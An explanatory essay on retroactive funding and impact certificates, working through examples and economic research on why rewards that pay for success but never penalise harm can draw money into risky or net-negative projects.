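# Retroactive rewards for risky projects that happened to turn out well

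## How paying for results after the fact works

Retroactive funding means paying for a project once its results are visible. A foundation that works this way reviews finished work, decides which of it was useful, and pays the people who did it or their backers. The payer is called the retroactive funder, or final buyer. Donors, a blockchain company and AI safety funders have tried versions of the idea since 2015. Supporters think that judging the past is easier than predicting the future, and that the prospect of a reward will draw people and money into useful work that grant-makers overlook. The main objection is that people who earn money from a success but lose nothing from a disaster can profit from projects that everyone expected to do more harm than good.

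### Grants, prizes and certificates

With a grant, the funder pays before the work is done. An applicant describes the project, the funder guesses whether it will succeed, and if a funded project fails, the money is gone.

With an announced prize, the sponsor publishes the terms, people do the work at their own expense, and the sponsor pays only the winners. AI Alignment Awards, a 2023 contest for ideas on two problems in AI safety, drew 118 submissions and awarded money for twelve. The people who submitted the other 106 had to cover any costs of that work themselves.

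Funders sometimes pay for work after the fact without having promised to. When refugees from Ukraine began arriving in Berlin in early 2022, a non-profit called ProjectTogether moved resources from its other projects to help them, and funders later paid for that work. Protocol Labs, a company that develops tools for this kind of funding, uses the case to introduce the idea. The company partly acknowledges that the example is slightly favourable, because this was an emergency and the late money balanced the budget of an organisation that already had resources to move. A group with no reserves could not have waited. ProjectTogether still bore the risk, as the recipient of an unannounced retroactive payment usually does, and would have had a shortfall if no funder had come forward.

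Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. In 2026, the fund paid for both finished and future work by the same researcher, Rubi Hudson. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, awarded Hudson $14,000 for a paper published the year before. The fund did not exist then, so Hudson cannot have written the paper in the hope of winning this prize. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, the fund also gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant for future work. The fund loses that $20,000 if the work comes to nothing, but it would not have paid the prize if the paper had failed.

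An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's impact, as the encyclopedia-style entry *Certificates of Impact* explains. An investor can provide a project's seed money by buying its certificate before the work starts, hoping to sell it later to a retroactive funder at a profit. A marketplace for such deals is called an impact market. Governments already use a similar arrangement, the social impact bond. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unusual funding models* describes how investors pay for a service up front and a donor or government repays them with a premium that depends on the good achieved. The payer of a bond commits at the start, whereas the holder of an impact certificate may never find a buyer.

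| Arrangement | Who pays for the work as it happens | When the funder pays | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Before the work | The funder |
| Announced prize | The entrant | After judging, on published terms | The entrant |
| Unannounced retroactive payment | Whoever does the work, or earlier backers | Afterwards, with no prior promise | Whoever does the work, or earlier backers |
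| Impact certificate | Investors | Afterwards, by buying the certificate | Investors |

### One project from seed money to final payment

*Impact Markets*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the practical details of such a system, gives a harmless example. A founder has a plan to end malaria in Senegal. It will cost $1 million and, if it works, bring the Senegalese $5 million in benefits. Ordinary foundations are unconvinced, so the founder goes to investors who know biotechnology, and they buy all the shares in the project for $1 million. The plan works. A foundation now sees $5 million worth of good and pays $5 million for the shares, so the investors get back five times what they put in. If the plan had failed, they would have lost their $1 million and the foundation would have paid nothing.

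Most investors cannot put up $1 million alone. The founder could instead sell 10,000 shares at $100 each, and the final payment would be $500 a share. But if the plan needs a $500,000 medicine factory and buyers take only $400,000 worth of shares, the factory can't be built and the shares are worthless. Investors who foresee this will stay away. The blog's preferred fix is an assurance contract, which the crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses. Each person pledges a sum, and the pledges bind only once they add up to the full amount.

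The founder in this example passes the whole reward to the investors. A founder who raised the same $1 million by selling only half the shares would keep $2.5 million of the reward, and the investors would get the other $2.5 million. Astral Codex Ten is undecided about whether to allow this, because it would encourage people to start good charities but would also mean that some charitable donations pay for personal luxuries such as yachts.

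The foundation paid $5 million for $5 million of good, so it got no bargain by waiting. A $1 million grant would have bought the same result if the foundation had believed in the plan. For the system to appeal to funders, the price has to be lower, and whether it can be depends on how likely the project was to succeed.

### Value before and after the outcome

The expected value of a project is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the malaria plan has a one in four chance of producing its $5 million of benefits and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.25 × $5 million, or $1.25 million, which is a little more than its $1 million cost. The $1.25 million is the plan's ex ante value, its expected value based on what people could know before it began. Its ex post value is its value once the outcome is known, which will be either $5 million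 or zero. Both values are calculated before subtracting the cost. A project can have a low ex ante value and still have a high ex post value.

Now take a project that can also do damage. It has a 60% chance of bringing $5 million in benefits and a 40% chance of causing $10 million in harm. The sum is

0.6 × $5 million − 0.4 × $10 million = $3 million − $4 million = −$1 million.

This project is net-negative, meaning its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Nobody who knew these odds and cared about everyone affected would start it. But it has a 60% chance of turning out well. If it does, its ex post value is $5 million, the same as the malaria plan's when that succeeds, so a buyer who looked only at results could not tell the two apart.

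### Why funders want the system

The basic argument is that it is easier to judge which projects succeeded than to predict which ones will. Someone who runs a grants programme has to decide which diseases to attack and how, often without being an epidemiologist, and has no easy way to ask all the world's epidemiologists. A final buyer only has to work out what did succeed. Astral Codex Ten gives penicillin as an obvious success and flying cars as an obvious failure. Optimism, a company whose network runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, bases its own programme on the same idea, that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what might be.

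Penicillin's impact is about as easy to judge as any. The effects of a research paper or a policy campaign can stay in dispute for decades, and Protocol Labs concedes that its tools do not solve the problem of evaluating impact. Even so, a funder can know more about a project afterwards than in advance, because it still has whatever it could have learned beforehand and can also see whether the team held together and whether the project worked.

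A second argument for impact markets is that investors, using their own money, do the forecasting needed to decide which projects get seed funding, and those who forecast well earn more. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which many malaria charities each need $1 million, and one in four will succeed and produce $5 million of benefits. A foundation that makes grants without special knowledge has to fund four charities, for $4 million, to get one success on average. An investor who picks winners half the time needs to fund only two, for $2 million. If the foundation buys the successful charity's certificate from the investor for between $2 million and $4 million, both come out ahead. At $3 million, the investor makes $1 million on average and the foundation saves $1 million.

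The same reasoning works for other numbers. If each project costs *c*, the investor's success rate is *p* and the foundation's is *q*, then on average the investor spends *c*/*p* for each success and the foundation would have spent *c*/*q*. When *p* is larger than *q*, both gain from any price between these two amounts, provided the success is worth that price to the foundation. If they are equally good at picking projects, the two amounts are the same, and the foundation gains only the time it saves on assessing proposals. Real investors will also want compensation for the risk and the wait, which raises the lowest price they will accept.

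Investors bear the cost of failure in any single project, and a foundation never has to explain to its donors why it paid for one that failed. Over many projects, though, investors stay in business only if the price of the successes covers the failures too. The $2 million at the bottom of the range is the cost of one project that worked and one that did not. The foundation therefore still pays for failures, but it avoids the risk that its own picks turn out worse than expected.

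The gain disappears when a project is plainly good from the start, because no one needs a shrewd investor to spot it. A grant is cheaper in that case because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the surplus from a retroactive reward would go to whoever bought the underpriced certificate fastest.

Protocol Labs also argues that retroactive funders have more reason to want honest evaluations. Once a grant-maker has paid in full for a project, neither the grant-maker nor the team wants to hear that it achieved little. A retroactive funder hasn't yet spent its money and wants to know where it would do the most good, so it benefits from a frank assessment. That seems right about funders, but teams have a stronger reason to exaggerate their results than they would under an upfront grant.

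Retroactive rewards encourage work only if people expect to receive them. A surprise payment comes too late to cause the work it rewards and can only persuade other people that similar payments will follow. Funders therefore have to make believable promises. Protocol Labs gives the hypothetical example of a funder who commits to spending $5 million every six months for ten years on work that protects biodiversity. Funders must also promise enough money. If a funder sets aside $1 million and investors together buy $10 million of certificates, the investors will get back ten cents on the dollar on average, however good the projects were. If there is only one big buyer, a new chief executive with different tastes can wipe out investments that were sound when people made them. Astral Codex Ten favors having many large funders with open-ended commitments, but acknowledges that this describes a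 mature market more than a way to start one.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact in 2014. His central rule was that a donor should pay as much for the certificate of a good deed as they would have paid to make the deed happen. A year later, he and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, tested the idea with the Impact Purchase, which offered $10,000 in ten rounds of $1,000 for projects that people had already completed (Christiano and Grace, 2015). Each seller was supposed to name as their asking price the smallest sum for which they would be willing to undo the good their project had done. An auction designed to reward honest asking prices set the awards, and the buyers bought at most a little less than half of each project's impact.

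Christiano and Grace bought only finished work for practical reasons. As they argued in *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), this spared them from predicting results and checking that grantees kept their word, and it rewarded performance over skill at fundraising. They also saw that the scheme left a gap, because projects need capital before they have results. Small projects might grow step by step with money earned from earlier ones, or the people doing the work might finance it themselves.

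In 2021 Optimism and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a larger version called retroactive public goods funding. A body called the "Results Oracle" would commit to rewarding projects that had proved their worth. Matuschak notes in *Retroactive public goods funding* that the proposal left open how the oracle would choose; experts might draw up a list, or the oracle might pay through a token for each project. Optimism began that same year with $1 million for 58 projects, according to its *RetroPGF Round 1*, and has since continued the funding in its own tokens. By August 2026 about 76 million of the 859 million tokens reserved for the purpose were in circulation, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026).

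Dawn Drescher's "Toward Impact Markets", published in 2022 under the name Denis Drescher, developed certificates into a fuller plan for a market. Prize committees would be the final buyers, contracts would fix who owns which share of a project's impact, and investors could find both on an auction platform. Drescher also warned that such a market could do harm, and proposed small, closed trials first.

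Retroactive funding for AI safety remains scarce in 2026. Harms reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund paid $27,000 in prizes for existing work in July and another $48,000 at the end of September, and plans to pay more than $60,000 in December. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) invites researchers to team up with investors on something like impact certificates. Advance funding is far larger. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

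## Why rewards that ignore harm can finance harmful projects

The net-negative project described earlier has a 60% chance of $5 million in benefits and a 40% chance of $10 million in harm. Suppose a foundation has promised to buy the certificates of successful projects for whatever the results are worth. An investor who puts up the seed money then has a 60% chance of collecting $5 million and a 40% chance of collecting nothing, for an expected payout of $3 million. If the work costs less than that, the investor can expect to make money, even though the project's expected harm exceeds its expected benefits. This can happen even when everyone is honest, the investor gets the odds right, and the foundation pays exactly what the benefits are worth.

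Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) set out the general argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Their argument needs four premises:

1. If a project turns out well, its certificates are worth money.
2. If it fails, they are worth nothing, and if it does enormous harm they are also worth nothing.
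3. Investors put their money where they expect to profit.
4. Some projects could do a great deal of harm.

It follows that a certificate can sell for a high price even if everyone believes the project will do more harm than good.

The argument rests mainly on the premise that an owner loses no more money on a disastrous project than on one that achieves nothing. Ofer pointed out, in a note on the entry *Certificates of Impact*, that a certificate can never have a negative market price, however horrible the results, because nobody has to buy one and an owner can always walk away. One reader of Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, *Certificates of Impact*, considered what might happen if a certificate's value could be negative. Suppose you save a man's life, write yourself a certificate for it, and he turns out to be an axe murderer. You might have to pay someone to take the certificate, or you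 might just hide it. Christiano conceded that the system offers no protection against people doing bad things, and left that job to the law and other existing safeguards. The same discussion also included a warning that certificates would encourage risky altruistic activities, such as big political changes and dangerous technology.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think Ryan Carey, another researcher in the movement, was probably the first to point out the risk. Ofer later updated the earlier note to mention that Carey's comment may have prompted it.

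Drescher calls the problem "distribution mismatch". An investor can lose no more than the stake and may gain a great deal, whereas the project can also do great harm to the world. In a comment on the post *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Drescher explained that to someone who cares only about profit, a project that will turn out either extremely good or extremely bad looks the same as one that will turn out either extremely good or neutral. Drescher has also compared the market to a first-aid quiz that counts only correct answers, so that someone who ticks every box gets full marks even though the treatment they chose would kill the patient.

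### How large the gap is

Let *V* be a project's value to everyone it affects, in dollars, before subtracting what the work costs. A funder who pays in full for good results and charges nothing for bad ones pays max(*V*, 0), meaning *V* or zero, whichever is larger. Any value of *V* splits into a benefit part and a harm part, one of which is always zero:

*V* = max(*V*, 0) − max(−*V*, 0).

Averaging over all the possible outcomes, with E for the average, and moving the harm to the other side gives

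E[max(*V*, 0)] = E[*V*] + E[max(−*V*, 0)].

The left-hand side is the expected reward. The last term is the expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's size times its probability. So the expected reward exceeds the project's expected value by the expected harm. In the opening example, the expected value is −$1 million and the expected harm is 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, so the investor's expected reward is $3 million.

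A project with cost *c*, expected benefit *B* and expected harm *H* is worth doing if *B* − *H* is greater than *c*, but investors will fund it whenever *B* is greater than *c*. They will therefore fund projects that aren't worth doing when *B* lies between *c* and *c* + *H*. If *H* is close to zero, as it is for handing out bed nets, there are hardly any such projects and the reward works as its supporters intend. The range is wider for types of work that can do more harm.

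With only one good outcome, the investor's test is simpler still. If the chance of success is *p* and the reward for success is *R*, the investment is profitable on average when

*pR* > *c*.

This formula does not include the size of the harm. The investor's premium for risk and waiting and a funder's paying less than the full value of the results both make the test harder to pass, but they do so for good projects as well.

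### A malaria cure with a one in four chance of disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with a variation on the malaria plan. The plan still costs $1 million and has a benefit of $5 million, but it now also has a 25% chance of giving everyone in Senegal cancer, a loss of $100 million.

The investor's side of the sum is short. There is a 75% chance of selling the certificate for $5 million and a 25% chance of selling it for nothing, so the expected income is 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million on an outlay of $1 million. For everyone else, the project is terrible:

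0.75 × $5 million − 0.25 × $100 million = $3.75 million − $25 million = −$21.25 million.

Subtracting the cost lowers the project's expected value from −$21.25 million to −$22.25 million. Both figures assume that the bad outcome is worth −$100 million in total. Alexander gets −$20 million because he counts the $5 million benefit in both outcomes, which would mean that the people who got cancer were also cured of malaria. The investor expects $3.75 million under either assumption.

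A donor who cared about everyone affected would fund the treatment only if its expected value exceeded the $1 million cost, which requires a chance of disaster below about 3.8%. The investor would fund it at any chance below 80%. If the possible loss were $100 billion instead of $100 million, the donor's limit would fall almost to zero, while the investor's would stay at 80%.

If outcomes are independent, an investor who funds many such projects is almost certain to profit. Ten projects would cost $10 million. On average, 7.5 would succeed and bring in $37.5 million, while the other 2.5 would do $250 million of damage. The chance that the investor loses money overall is about 3 in 100,000. The foundation would own certificates only for projects that really succeeded, each bought at a fair price.

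### The pull towards risk among good projects

A funder that refuses to pay for projects with negative expected value could still encourage people to choose the worse of two projects. Suppose two projects each cost $500,000. One is certain to produce $2 million of value. The other has a 50% chance of producing $10 million of value and a 50% chance of causing $8 million in harm, so its expected value is $1 million. Both are worth more than they cost, but the safe one is better.

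| | Expected value | Expected reward | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain +$2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Even chance of +$10 million or −$8 million | $1 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |

An investor who can fund only one of the two projects will choose the gamble, because its expected profit is three times as large. A founder who has time for only one and keeps a share of the certificate will make the same choice. The difference grows as the outcomes spread further apart. An even chance of +$100 million or −$98 million still has an expected value of $1 million, but its expected reward is $50 million.

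This may matter more in practice than the malaria example, because few people set out to run projects with a 25% chance of giving a country cancer, while many have to choose between a careful and a bolder version of a project. One commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post said that some of the most important fields now get much of their attention from people trying to do good, and worried that an impact market could replace it with "attention from people earnestly trying to do high-variance things".

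### Why agreement about the odds does not help

Better information, the usual remedy for markets in which buyers know too little, would not fix this problem. Ofer's example in the same discussion is a net-negative project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million. They are therefore worth $100,000 today. A trader who objects to the harm and bets on a lower price will lose money on average, because $100,000 is an accurate forecast of what funders will pay, and funders will ignore the harm when they pay.

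Ofer also uses OpenAI as an example, without claiming that the company is net-negative. Suppose everyone in effective altruism had thought it was net-negative when it was founded. If investors had seen a 10% chance that a future funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates, the certificates could still have sold for about $100 million, ignoring interest. Public criticism would have lowered the price only if it had made a future payment less likely.

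Ofer points out that a market that pays only for successes can fund a project that nobody thought was worth doing. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, which people who worry about well-meaning mistakes often have in mind. In the unilateralist's curse, several people could each take a risky step alone, and the one who most overestimates its benefits goes ahead, so at least one person must think the step is a good idea. Disagreement among funders makes the market's problem worse, but the problem can occur without it.

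Such a market might still do more good than harm overall, because it would also fund good projects that grant-makers had missed. To compare the two effects, Ofer imagines that donors pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years' time. Some projects get money because of the pledge, and others go without because the $10 million is no longer available for grants. A funder would have judged in advance that the projects that lose out were worth doing, whereas the projects that gain only need a chance of looking good later. Ofer tentatively thinks the losses outweigh the gains. If a project gets funded only because the market exists, every ordinary funder in the field has also passed it over, and some of them may have had good reasons.

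Lack of funding is weak evidence against a project if funders never heard of it or had no time to assess it. The risk of funding overlooked projects depends on how many of them could do serious harm, and Ofer and Drescher disagree about that. Ofer thinks that most work with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, also has a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher calls this an unusual opinion and usually finds few ways in which a typical forum post on such topics could do harm. If Ofer is right, the expected harm is large across the whole field, and a market that ignores it is close to useless as a guide. On Drescher's view, the problem is a limited number of dangerous projects, which someone might be able to screen out.

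### Gambling late to rescue a failing project

The reward can also make a project that began as a good one dangerous. Suppose the original, harmless malaria plan has spent $900,000 of its $1 million when the team finds that its medicine does not work, so the certificate is about to become worthless. With the last $100,000, the team could try an untested treatment that has a 10% chance of producing the $5 million benefit, a 20% chance of doing $20 million of harm, and otherwise no effect. The expected value is $0.5 million − $4 million = −$3.5 million, but the certificate's owners would expect to receive $500,000 from spending the $100,000.

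Owners are more tempted to gamble once they have spent most of a project's money. A project that costs $1 million and might earn $5 million needs at least a 20% chance of success to attract an investor. Once $900,000 has been spent, only $100,000 is still at stake, so the owners gain on average from any gamble with better than a 2% chance. A funder who later asks whether the project looked sensible when it began will find that it did.

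Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn that this could also happen when people launch something safe and later expand it to include riskier work. Drescher and two colleagues, who were building an impact market at the time, replied that a certificate covers a particular project, so if the team does something else, the funder has nothing to buy. Ofer answered that this works only for specific certificates, since a certificate for starting an organisation, for example, could cover almost anything the organisation later did.

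Ofer seems to have the stronger argument. A certificate for handing out 1,000 copies of a leaflet at one railway station leaves little room for a change of plan, but one to "end malaria in Senegal" would cover the untested treatment. Research is even harder to specify in advance, because researchers are supposed to change course when their first idea fails.

### When nobody survives to collect

Drescher describes the risk of extinction as a separate form of the mismatch. If a bet goes wrong and everyone dies, the investor loses only money that nobody would be left to spend.

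Suppose an investor believes there is a 25% chance that an AI disaster will kill everyone, whether or not a particular project gets funding. The project costs $1 million and has an 18% chance of earning $5 million, so its expected income is $900,000. That is less than its cost, so the investor should ordinarily turn it down. But the investor has only a 75% chance of surviving to use $1 million kept in the bank, which makes that money worth $750,000 to them. The project's $900,000 already counts only futures where people survive, so the project looks better than keeping the money in the bank.

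The reasoning depends on the words "whether or not". An investor who thought this project would itself cause the disaster would have a strong selfish reason to stay out. The investor in the malaria plan has no such reason unless he lives in Senegal. Drescher worries that most investors will see their own contribution as too small to matter. They may tell themselves that somebody else will supply the money if they refuse. When enough people think this way, the project gets its funding and the risk rises for all of them. That is plausible for many small shareholders, but less so for a single backer who puts up the whole sum for a project no one else would fund.

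### Do investors really ignore harm?

The easiest premise to attack is that investors follow expected profit. Many people who would buy impact certificates already give money away, and most would be horrified to have funded a disaster. Investors who don't care about the harm itself may still want to protect their reputations.

The malaria example shows roughly how much conscience or reputation would have to matter to an investor to deter them. The investor expects to make $2.75 million after costs, and there is a one in four chance of disaster. The disaster would therefore have to feel like a personal loss of $11 million, since a quarter of $11 million is $2.75 million. Few people who have put $1 million into a charity project stand to lose that much in reputation, particularly if they hold the certificates anonymously or through a company. But it is not much to ask of conscience, since the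 investor would only have to treat each dollar of harm to the people of Senegal as a loss of 11 cents.

Less spectacular projects are harder to stop in this way. If the project in the opening example also costs $1 million, the investor expects a profit of $2 million. The project has a 40% chance of doing $10 million of harm, so the investor would have to treat each dollar of harm as a loss of 50 cents to turn it down. Ordinary decency may therefore keep people away from obviously monstrous projects but not from many that are merely bad.

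A second difficulty is that the certificates go to the highest bidder. Someone who gives no weight to harm would pay up to $3.75 million for the malaria certificate, while someone who counted each dollar of harm as 10 cents would stop at $1.25 million. If the scrupulous investor drops out, a single unscrupulous investor can still fund the project if they are rich enough. The project also needs a team willing to do the work, which is a real safeguard that the formula leaves out. But founders tend to be the people most convinced that their project will turn out well, and if they keep part of the certificate, they share the investor's financial interest.

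Good intentions do not remove that interest. The cryptocurrency investor in *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, plainly an altruist, had donated about $40,000 in a year and planned to sell the impact of the successful projects once a market existed, using the proceeds for more grants. Under that plan, a grant that did harm would bring in as much as one that did nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt apply the same reasoning to the people who set up impact markets, who might one day sell the credit for having done so. They argue that the prospect of a huge profit is likely to bias these people's judgment, however careful and altruistic they are.

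Drescher accepts that most investors care about more than profit, but thinks designers should plan for some who care only about profit and control a lot of money. One of Drescher's early ideas was to keep such people away by making the market rarely profitable and, at first, advertising it only to fairly altruistic people. Altruists who would have spent the money anyway might be delighted to get 50–80% of it back, and everyone else would stay out. This would probably make the market safer, although a project with a big enough upside could still pay off for a gambler who heard about it. It would also drive away the profit-seeking investors whose forecasts were much of the market's original appeal.

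## What economics has found about rewards without penalties

Company owners, fund managers and bankers often work under contracts that give them a share of the gains and spare them most of the losses. Economists have studied their behaviour since the 1970s. The results help to show how strong the temptation to take too much risk might be in an impact market, and which remedies have worked less well than hoped in finance.

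### Owners who gamble with borrowed money

The owners of a limited company can lose only the money they put in. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody lends $100 million to a business whose owner has invested $10,000. They argued that such an owner would look for long shots, since the owner keeps most of the winnings and the lenders bear most of the losses. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when your own possible loss is tiny.

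Suppose an owner puts in $10 million and borrows $90 million interest-free. A safe venture returns $110 million for certain. A risky one returns either $180 million or $20 million, with equal chances.

| | Average total return | Lenders' average share | Owner's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe venture | $110 million | $90 million | $20 million |
| Risky venture | $100 million | $55 million | $45 million |

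The risky venture is worth $10 million less overall, but it shifts $35 million from the lenders to the owner, so the owner ends up $25 million better off. An owner gains from choosing the worse venture whenever the amount shifted is larger than the value lost.

Lenders who expect the owner to gamble will lend only $55 million in return for a promise to repay $90 million, and the owner then can't afford either venture. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owner therefore bears the cost of the temptation to gamble and has good reason to accept restrictions, such as an outside audit or limits on dividends and further borrowing. These restrictions never protect lenders completely, because that would practically require them to run the firm.

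Impact certificates create the same temptation but lack this correction. In the malaria example with the cancer risk, the people of Senegal suffer if the bet fails, as lenders do. But they have no contract with the project, so they can't charge for bearing the risk or insist on an audit, and the project can raise money as cheaply as if they were in no danger. A retroactive funder could set conditions on their behalf, but only before the work began.

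### A fund manager with no skill

Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) showed that people with no talent for investing can collect much of the pay meant for the talented. Their 2007 working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game*, explains the trick with a fictional manager called Oz.

Oz opens a fund with $100 million of other people's money. He charges 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above the 4% that government bonds pay. At the start of the year he sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells about 111 of them at the fair price of $100,000 each, which brings in $11 million, and puts the full $111 million into government bonds so he can pay every buyer if the event occurs.

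If the event does not occur, which has a 90% chance, the fund has about $115.5 million and Oz reports a return of 15.5%. If it does occur, he pays $111 million to the buyers, and his investors are left with the year's interest of about $4.5 million. On average the fund earns about 4.4% before fees, hardly more than the 4% his investors could have earned by buying the bonds themselves, and his fees exceed the difference.

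Oz repeats this every year until the fund crashes:

| Year | Fund at start of year | Oz's fee if there is no crash | Chance of no crash by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 million | $4.3 million | 90% |
| 2 | $111.2 million | $4.8 million | 81% |
| 3 | $123.7 million | $5.3 million | 73% |
| 4 | $137.5 million | $5.9 million | 66% |
| 5 | $152.9 million | $6.6 million | 59% |

Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five good years, with about $27 million in fees and investors who have made 70% and think he is brilliant. His expected earnings, including the cases where the fund crashes, are more than $19 million.

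Anyone willing to risk losing all of a sum of money can multiply it by *x* with probability 1/*x*. The average gain is zero, since *x* × 1/*x* = 1. Beating a benchmark by 3% a year for ten years means multiplying the money by 1.03¹⁰, or 1.34, relative to that benchmark. An unskilled manager can therefore do it with probability 1/1.34, or 74%, and can expect to earn at least 74% of the fees of a manager who always succeeds.

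Investors cannot tell the two managers apart from past returns, because the returns are identical until the crash. The managers differ only in the probability of a crash, and a small probability takes a very long time to estimate from experience. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) imagined an investor who initially thinks skill and luck are equally likely and then watches a fund beat the market by 8% every year. The investor would need to see about 38 such years in a row to be 95% sure that the returns came from skill.

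A clean record is weak evidence that an organisation is safe if its failures would be rare and enormous. A laboratory with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year has a 60% chance of getting through a decade without one, so a funder who rewards its results each year would be paying partly for luck.

This does not mean that most clean records are fakes. Oz can create as much risk as he likes with a few trades, and the market pays him a fair price for it, but the founder of a bed-net charity can't do that. Fake records are a greater danger in fields where a team can get impressive results by taking a shortcut that usually does no harm.

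### What happens when managers must wait or pay

Delaying the bonus of a trader like Oz hardly changes his incentive to gamble. Noe and Young consider a trader who accepts a 5% chance each year of wiping out his fund and otherwise beats the market by 5%. His bonus is a fifth of the gain. If the bank pays him annually, he gets 1% of the fund each year, or 5% over five good years. If it pays him only at the end of the fifth year, he gets 5.6%, because the gains have compounded, but he has a 77% chance of lasting that long. Allowing for the chance of a crash, both arrangements pay him an average of about 4.3% of the fund.

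Foster and Young proved that any penalty that keeps out unskilled fund managers also keeps out skilled ones, if the unskilled managers care only about average profit. Suppose a manager has to deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund fails. An unskilled manager who tries to beat the market by 28% over five years has about a 22% chance of failing, so the deposit costs him $2.2 million on average. He will take part only if the fee for success is above $2.8 million. But a skilled manager could have earned 28% on that $10 million by investing it, so he also wants more than $2.8 million.

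This second result seems less threatening to impact markets than the first. It depends on the honest person having an equally profitable use for the deposit, which a star fund manager has but someone who runs a malaria charity seldom does. The first result, about waiting, depends only on the risk being small in any one year.

According to the abstract of *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, postponing bonuses or taking them back will not end the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. The equivalent for a retroactive funder would be to examine how a team did its work as well as the results. In *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful that the design of pay can help, and propose long contracts whose payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. Such contracts suit a fund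 that reports returns every year better than a project that ends with one certificate and one sale.

### The price of rewarding caution

Rewards for results are also poor at encouraging people to prevent disasters. Noe and Young show this with two employees whose efforts are worth the same to their firms. The first is a scientist who has a 1% chance of an invention worth £1 billion if she works hard, and no chance otherwise. Working hard costs her the equivalent of £10,000. A bonus of £1 million for the invention is just enough to motivate her, and since the firm pays it only 1% of the time, it costs £10,000 on average.

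The second employee is the risk manager of a bank worth £1 billion. There is a 1% chance of an event that will destroy the bank unless he has been diligent, and diligence costs him £10,000. His effort is worth £10 million on average to the bank, the same as the scientist's is to her firm. But if he neglects his job, the bank still survives 99% of the time. The bank can motivate him only by paying him £1 million whenever it survives, so that a 1% chance of losing the money outweighs the cost of diligence. A diligent manager always collects, so the bank spends 100 times as much as the scientist's firm to get the same effort. If he has a typical dislike of risk, the bank's cost falls to about £330,000, which is still 33 times what diligence costs him.

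Retroactive funding looks cheap because its supporters usually think of cases like the scientist's. A funder also wants her to test her invention properly, and a bonus for the invention does little to encourage that. If skipping the tests causes a disaster only one time in a hundred, she will usually collect the same reward for less work.

### Why a straight line discourages gambling

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, worked out how an employer should pay an employee who can secretly add risk. In their model, the employee works, privately sees how the work is going, and can then take any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. The employer sees only the final result.

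For example, a salesperson might get a $100,000 bonus only if sales reach $10 million. If sales are heading for $5 million, a gamble with an even chance of $10 million or zero makes the expected bonus $50,000. If they are heading for $8 million, a gamble with an 80% chance of $10 million and a 20% chance of zero makes it $80,000. In both cases the employer pays 1% of expected sales on average, the same as with a 1% commission, so the employer gains nothing from the target and sales become more variable.

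Economists call a pay schedule convex if it bends upwards, so that each improvement in results earns more than the one before. Wherever the schedule bends upwards, an employee can raise their average pay by gambling. Barron and colleagues proved that the employer can always do at least as well with a contract that gives the employee no reason to gamble. If the employee cares only about average pay and has limited means to cover losses, pay under the best contract rises in a straight line with results. If the employee couldn't gamble, the employer would prefer to save the money for the very highest results, because those are the strongest sign of hard work. When gambling is itself a burden for the employee, the best contract can bend upwards a little.

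Suppose a reward equals a project's benefits but never falls below zero, however much harm the project does. Making a project riskier without changing its average outcome then raises the investor's expected reward only if the project could end in harm. A certain benefit of $2 million and an even chance of $4 million or nothing, for example, have the same expected reward. If a funder buys only the few most impressive certificates, investors also have a reason to gamble between good outcomes, because modest successes earn nothing.

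Making the reward rise in a straight line with the outcome is difficult when investors cannot lose more than their stake. The payment would have to start at zero for the worst possible outcome and rise from there. In the malaria example, the worst outcome is a loss of $100 million and the best is a gain of $5 million. If success is to earn $5 million, a project that achieves nothing has to earn $4.76 million, because its outcome is $100 million better than the worst. Investors would avoid the cancer risk, since the dangerous treatment has an expected reward of only $3.75 million, but they would also rush to fund projects that achieve nothing. A straight line is affordable in a sales department, where the worst year is not so far from a normal one. When the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, it works only if somebody can be made to pay for the harm.

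### How strongly people respond

These models assume that people seek expected income. The best evidence on how much executives do this comes from stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The right is valuable if the shares go up, and the executive doesn't use it if they fall, whether by 10% or by 90%.

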